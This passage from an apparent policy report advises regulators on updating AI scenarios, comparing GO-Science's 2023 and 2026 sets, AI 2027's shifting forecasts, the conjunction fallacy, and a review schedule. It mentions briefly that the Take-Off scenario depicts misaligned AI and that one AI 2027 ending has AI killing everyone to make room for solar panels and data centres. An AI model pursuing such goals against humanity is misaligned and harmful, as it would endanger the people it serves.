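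### How consultation makes scenarios older

Consultation usually adds legitimacy, but it takes time. Suppose the devices regulator finishes a draft and then consults for six months. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/7), or 1.8, before the regulator publishes. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2. The rule itself will take longer. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass (CFG, *The closing window for AI governance*).

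A regulator can keep a scenario more current by consulting only on the parts that change slowly, such as who might be harmed and what would count as a serious failure. It can then add the capability figures in the last two weeks before publication.

The first set of scenarios from GO-Science shows how a delay in publishing can shorten the time scenarios are in use. GO-Science developed the set in 2023 and dated the report January 2024, but published it 15 months later, in April 2025. A second set replaced it in June 2026, so the public had the first set for only 14 months. The January 2024 text already included the workshops with members of the public, so the delay apparently added no one's views to the report.

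GO-Science had warned that parts of it might soon become dated, and several did:

- The narratives list "key turning points in 2025", such as a shortage of chips that only the largest developers can afford. A quarter of 2025 was over when the report came out.
- The report treats an open model as capable as GPT-4 as something that might happen one day. According to the Government Office for Science, Chinese open-weight models have been close behind the best systems since January 2025, three months before publication.
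- For 2030, the lowest point on the capability scale is AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By mid-2026, AI agents were already planning and carrying out long tasks with little help.

The last example matters most for anyone testing a rule, because reality had passed the bottom of the range about four years early. A regulator using that end of the range would have tested its rule against a future that could no longer happen.

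### What changed between the two sets

An annex to the 2026 report matches the old scenarios with the new ones. GO-Science also renamed some of the factors. "Safety" became "security", and "level and distribution of use" became "adoption".

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, and access improves | Developers can find new uses for existing models, so AI is unlikely to disappoint outright. A 1 now marks the lowest plausible adoption |
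| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more about the benefits of open-weight models | The scenario should show progress slowing down |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 | Many firms must adopt AI before it can displace many workers |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 | The story should be clearer about misaligned AI and the AI race |
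| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place | The two old scenarios overlapped, and the set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

Some of these changes respond to events, and others are corrections. The new evidence on AI agents, investment and rivalry between the US and China reflects changes in the world since 2023. The new score for Transformation Economy corrects an old mistake, because widespread job losses would have required widespread adoption in 2023 too. Peer reviewers prompted another correction, which was to separate job losses from adoption.

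When GO-Science revises a scenario, a regulator should record whether the revision corrects a mistake or reflects a change in the world. If it corrects a mistake, a stress test that relied on the old version may have been wrong from the start. If the world has changed, the test may have been sound when officials ran it, and they only need to run it again.

The scores can't show whether AI became more or less capable from one edition to the next, because each scale is relative to what seemed plausible at the time. For example, AI Wild West scored 3 for capability with "moderately capable systems", while Open Frontier scores only 1, although its AI writes nearly all code and can run weeks-long cyberattacks.

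### The 2026 set after six months

The Government Office for Science tried to make its new scenarios last longer by describing outcomes in 2030, such as which tasks people still do better than AI, instead of following individual models. This has worked fairly well for open-ended tasks. AI still struggles with them in the slow-progress scenarios, and none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work in November met its standard for employees.

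The set of scenarios has become outdated faster on checkable tasks. In its slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete coding and similar work that would take an experienced person days. METR's figure for public models in November was already up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, though at a success rate of only 50%. The scenarios in this trajectory assume that progress continues until 2028, so their description of 2030 now looks too modest.

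The report also leaves two different impressions of how fast time horizons are growing. Its annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, but its introduction cites the same two measurements as Mills, which imply about three months. A policy team using the annex's figure would project much slower progress than one using the introduction's measurements.

The fastest scenario, Take-Off, may also be set too late. In it, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This forecast is well outside the mainstream, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a roughly similar milestone around 2050. But a set of scenarios meant to stretch officials' thinking should include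 a date that a serious group of forecasters considers about as likely as not. A variant of Take-Off that starts in late 2027 would be enough.

### Names, charts and people

Officials are more likely to use a scenario that they can remember in a meeting. The new names are all one or two words, and "This fails in Take-Off" is easier to say than "This fails in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge." However, short names can mislead. Slow Burn sounds like a future in which little happens, but in that scenario AI writes nearly all the code.

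GO-Science also replaced its slider charts with radar charts, which plot the six scores on spokes and join them into a shape. The shapes make the scenarios easy to tell apart, but their sizes aren't meaningful. A shape's area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores, so it depends on the order of the spokes. Rearranging them could make the shape for Take-Off about a third larger or a fifth smaller without changing any score. A larger shape also doesn't necessarily mean a better future, because one of the spokes is job losses.

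Year-by-year stories help readers see how one event leads to another, but they go out of date soonest, as the turning points for 2025 did. The 2023 narratives also had a useful "key question" after each theme, such as who is accountable for the effects of advanced open-source AI. The standard sections of the 2026 narratives don't include these. Instead, GO-Science uses one general list of prompts to ask departments what they would measure to know which future was approaching. Agreeing on some of these indicators centrally would save effort, since every department needs to know how capable AI is.

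Officials also need help applying the scenarios. The Government Office for Science plans briefings, workshops and guidance, and its Foresight team offers to work with departments. Using the same baseline scenarios makes departments' plans easier to compare, but any gap in those scenarios carries over into every plan. When the baseline changes, each adapted version needs checking too, so every stress test should name the edition it used.

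### How much officials use them

GO-Science says that departments have used the first set widely and that it is "in regular demand", but doesn't say how many departments used it or what they did with it. The departments that contributed to the second set were clearly interested in it, but that doesn't show that they have used it. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) explains how departments are supposed to use the second set but gives no example of one doing so.

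The health department's adaptation is still the best-documented case, but the public account of it stops before any decision. The Foresight team could keep a simple register, which would produce better evidence. For each exercise, it would list the department, the policy, the scenario edition used, and whether the policy was changed within six months.

### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* has probably reached more people than any official set of scenarios. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a single dated story with alternative endings. In the story, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and each generation helps build a more intelligent one. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres.

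US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the story in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. CFG recommends the story to policymakers alongside the OECD's work. This is good evidence that people in government know the story, but not that they changed a policy because of it.

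Its authors have changed their expectations several times.

| Date | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI would most likely be able to program autonomously in 2027, though some of the team expected it later |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for the same milestone was mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
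| November 2026 | The whole team thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 |

The dates don't form a single series because they refer to different milestones. A developer with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This milestone is harder to reach than an Automated Coder, which only has to be more valuable than the company's human software engineers.

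News reports added to the confusion. In January, Antena 3 ran a headline saying that the end of the world would come later. Its report gave the new forecast for autonomous programming as the early 2030s, which was later than Kokotajlo's own median. Within three months, he had brought his date forward again.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that change. New models had kept up with the fast trend in METR's measurements, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. A regulator reading such an update should separate new measurements from new opinions about what the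 measurements mean.

The November change came mostly from METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that the use of AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and admitted there might be errors. They also want a pause in frontier AI development, which may affect how legitimate their forecasts seem to readers who don't want one.

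### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. A more precise criticism is that the scenario's detail makes it more convincing, when it should make it less convincing because each added detail could be wrong.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. In a study the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the break could also happen without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason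 for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

Suppose a story about AI has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the writer then adds that China steals the leading model, which has a 50% chance given the other steps, the story becomes more exciting but its probability falls to about 16%.

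The same example shows the limits of the criticism. If the five steps end in a take-off whether or not China steals the model, the chance of a take-off is still at least 33%, and other routes could lead to one too. A regulator mostly needs to prepare for the outcome, so it can doubt nearly every detail of *AI 2027* and still take very fast progress seriously.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main defence of the detail in *AI 2027* is that it lets people check their work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they say they deliberately filled the story with concrete, falsifiable predictions. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In the story, the take-off lasts from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would instead run from late 2027 to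 mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected slower growth in computing power to delay it further, before allowing for any help from AI itself.

By November 2026, they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. Naam compared the story with OpenAI's data and concluded that progress was well behind it. Both can be right, because the story makes dozens of predictions and progress can be ahead of it on one measure and behind on another.

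Kokotajlo also says that the team already expected later dates than 2027 when it published. This defence is reasonable because the most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose the chance of a milestone is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that the milestone does not happen in 2027. However, few people who remember a title with a year in it will remember this distinction.

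Grading also doesn't fully answer the criticism, because it shows how individual predictions turned out, while the fallacy concerns how readers judged the whole story beforehand. A set of contrasting scenarios deals with that better, because readers go from a convincing story about a take-off to a convincing one about a slowdown.

### Whether scenarios change judgements and decisions

Most experiments on scenarios come from outside AI, and their results are mixed. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) found that building scenarios tended to widen the ranges management students estimated for uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, since people's ranges tend to be too narrow. He argued that scenarios reduce overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes a neglected future feel possible.

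*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) found that working through scenarios can lead experts to judge too many futures likely. After considering detailed scenarios for questions such as whether Canada would break up, experts gave incompatible futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this error. A regulator can catch it by asking officials for the probabilities of incompatible futures before and after a workshop and adding them up.

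Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced management students' framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. But the students didn't have to deal with ministers, budgets or lobbyists, and none of these studies shows what an official would decide months later.

The case studies by Cash and colleagues are closer to real decisions. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers asked scientists what would happen to groundwater if the authorities capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser passed questions and results between the two sides, in a process that began in the 1970s. By the late 1990s, several districts in Texas wanted to regulate pumping but had no such links. Their managers lacked the evidence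 to persuade local people that regulation was worthwhile, or to show which rules would work.

Cash and colleagues found a similar contrast in climate forecasting. A centre for the Pacific islands, founded in 1994, held regular meetings with water managers, farmers and emergency officials and gave them local forecasts. Southern Africa had no equivalent organisation, and farmers there often received forecasts late or didn't know how to interpret them.

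These comparisons suggest that having a team to help officials apply scenarios may matter more than the quality of the report. The places also differed in wealth, institutions and politics, so the comparisons aren't proof. The Nebraska models and Pacific forecasts were also more precise than any AI scenario can be.

No published trial seems to have compared officials who used AI scenarios to review a rule with officials who didn't. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. The devices regulator could give 40 officials the same draft rule, choose 20 at random to use the scenarios, and ask assessors who don't know who used them to count the serious weaknesses each official finds. A trial of that size would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Several regulators could pool their results to detect a smaller one.

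### A schedule for reviews

How often to review a scenario depends on how fast its numbers go out of date. If a figure is still useful until the real value has changed by a factor of *k*, and that value doubles every *d* months, the regulator should review it every

*d* × log₂ *k* months.

Reviewing scenarios after every fourfold increase in AI time horizons would mean a review every 14 months if time horizons double every seven months, and about every seven months at the newer rate. Even at the slower rate, time horizons would grow 18-fold in the 29 months between the date on GO-Science's first report and the publication of its second. The following schedule should suit most regulators.

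| When | What to review | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Signposts and every dated claim | One named analyst, in about two days | A one-page note |
| Every six months | Figures for capability, adoption, caseload and staffing | The policy team and a technical adviser, in about a week | A new edition with a list of changes |
| Every year | The choice of uncertainties, the lowest and highest outcomes, and any missing combinations | Outside experts and people affected by the rules, as well as staff | Scenarios to keep, merge, replace or add |
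| Before each formal stage of a rule | Whether the last stress test still holds | The team drafting the rule | A new test if any important figure has changed |

The analyst needs protected time to update the scenarios, because a busy regulator can miss deadlines just as forecasting specialists have. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but its second-quarter update came out in mid-August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) attribute the delay to other publications and the work of changing their model.

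Some events should force a revision before the next date in the schedule:

- AI can already do what the least capable scenario describes for 2030.
- Two independent groups publish evidence that a major development could come at least a year earlier or later than any scenario allows.
- A serious incident or a foreign government's decision contradicts an assumption that all the scenarios share.
- The publisher replaces the broad set.
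- Parliament gives the regulator new duties or powers.

The 2026 GO-Science set already meets the first condition on checkable tasks, so a regulator using it should raise the level of AI capability in Slow Burn and Open Frontier now. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because the November forecast of a take-off before 2028 comes from one group and relies heavily on METR's study of one company. The regulator could write the early Take-Off variant as a precaution and leave the main scenario unchanged until someone else finds similar evidence.

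A new edition shouldn't automatically restart a public consultation. The regulator can use one edition throughout, so that everyone comments on the same text, and publish a short list of what has changed since. It should reopen the consultation only if the new figures would change which rule it recommends.
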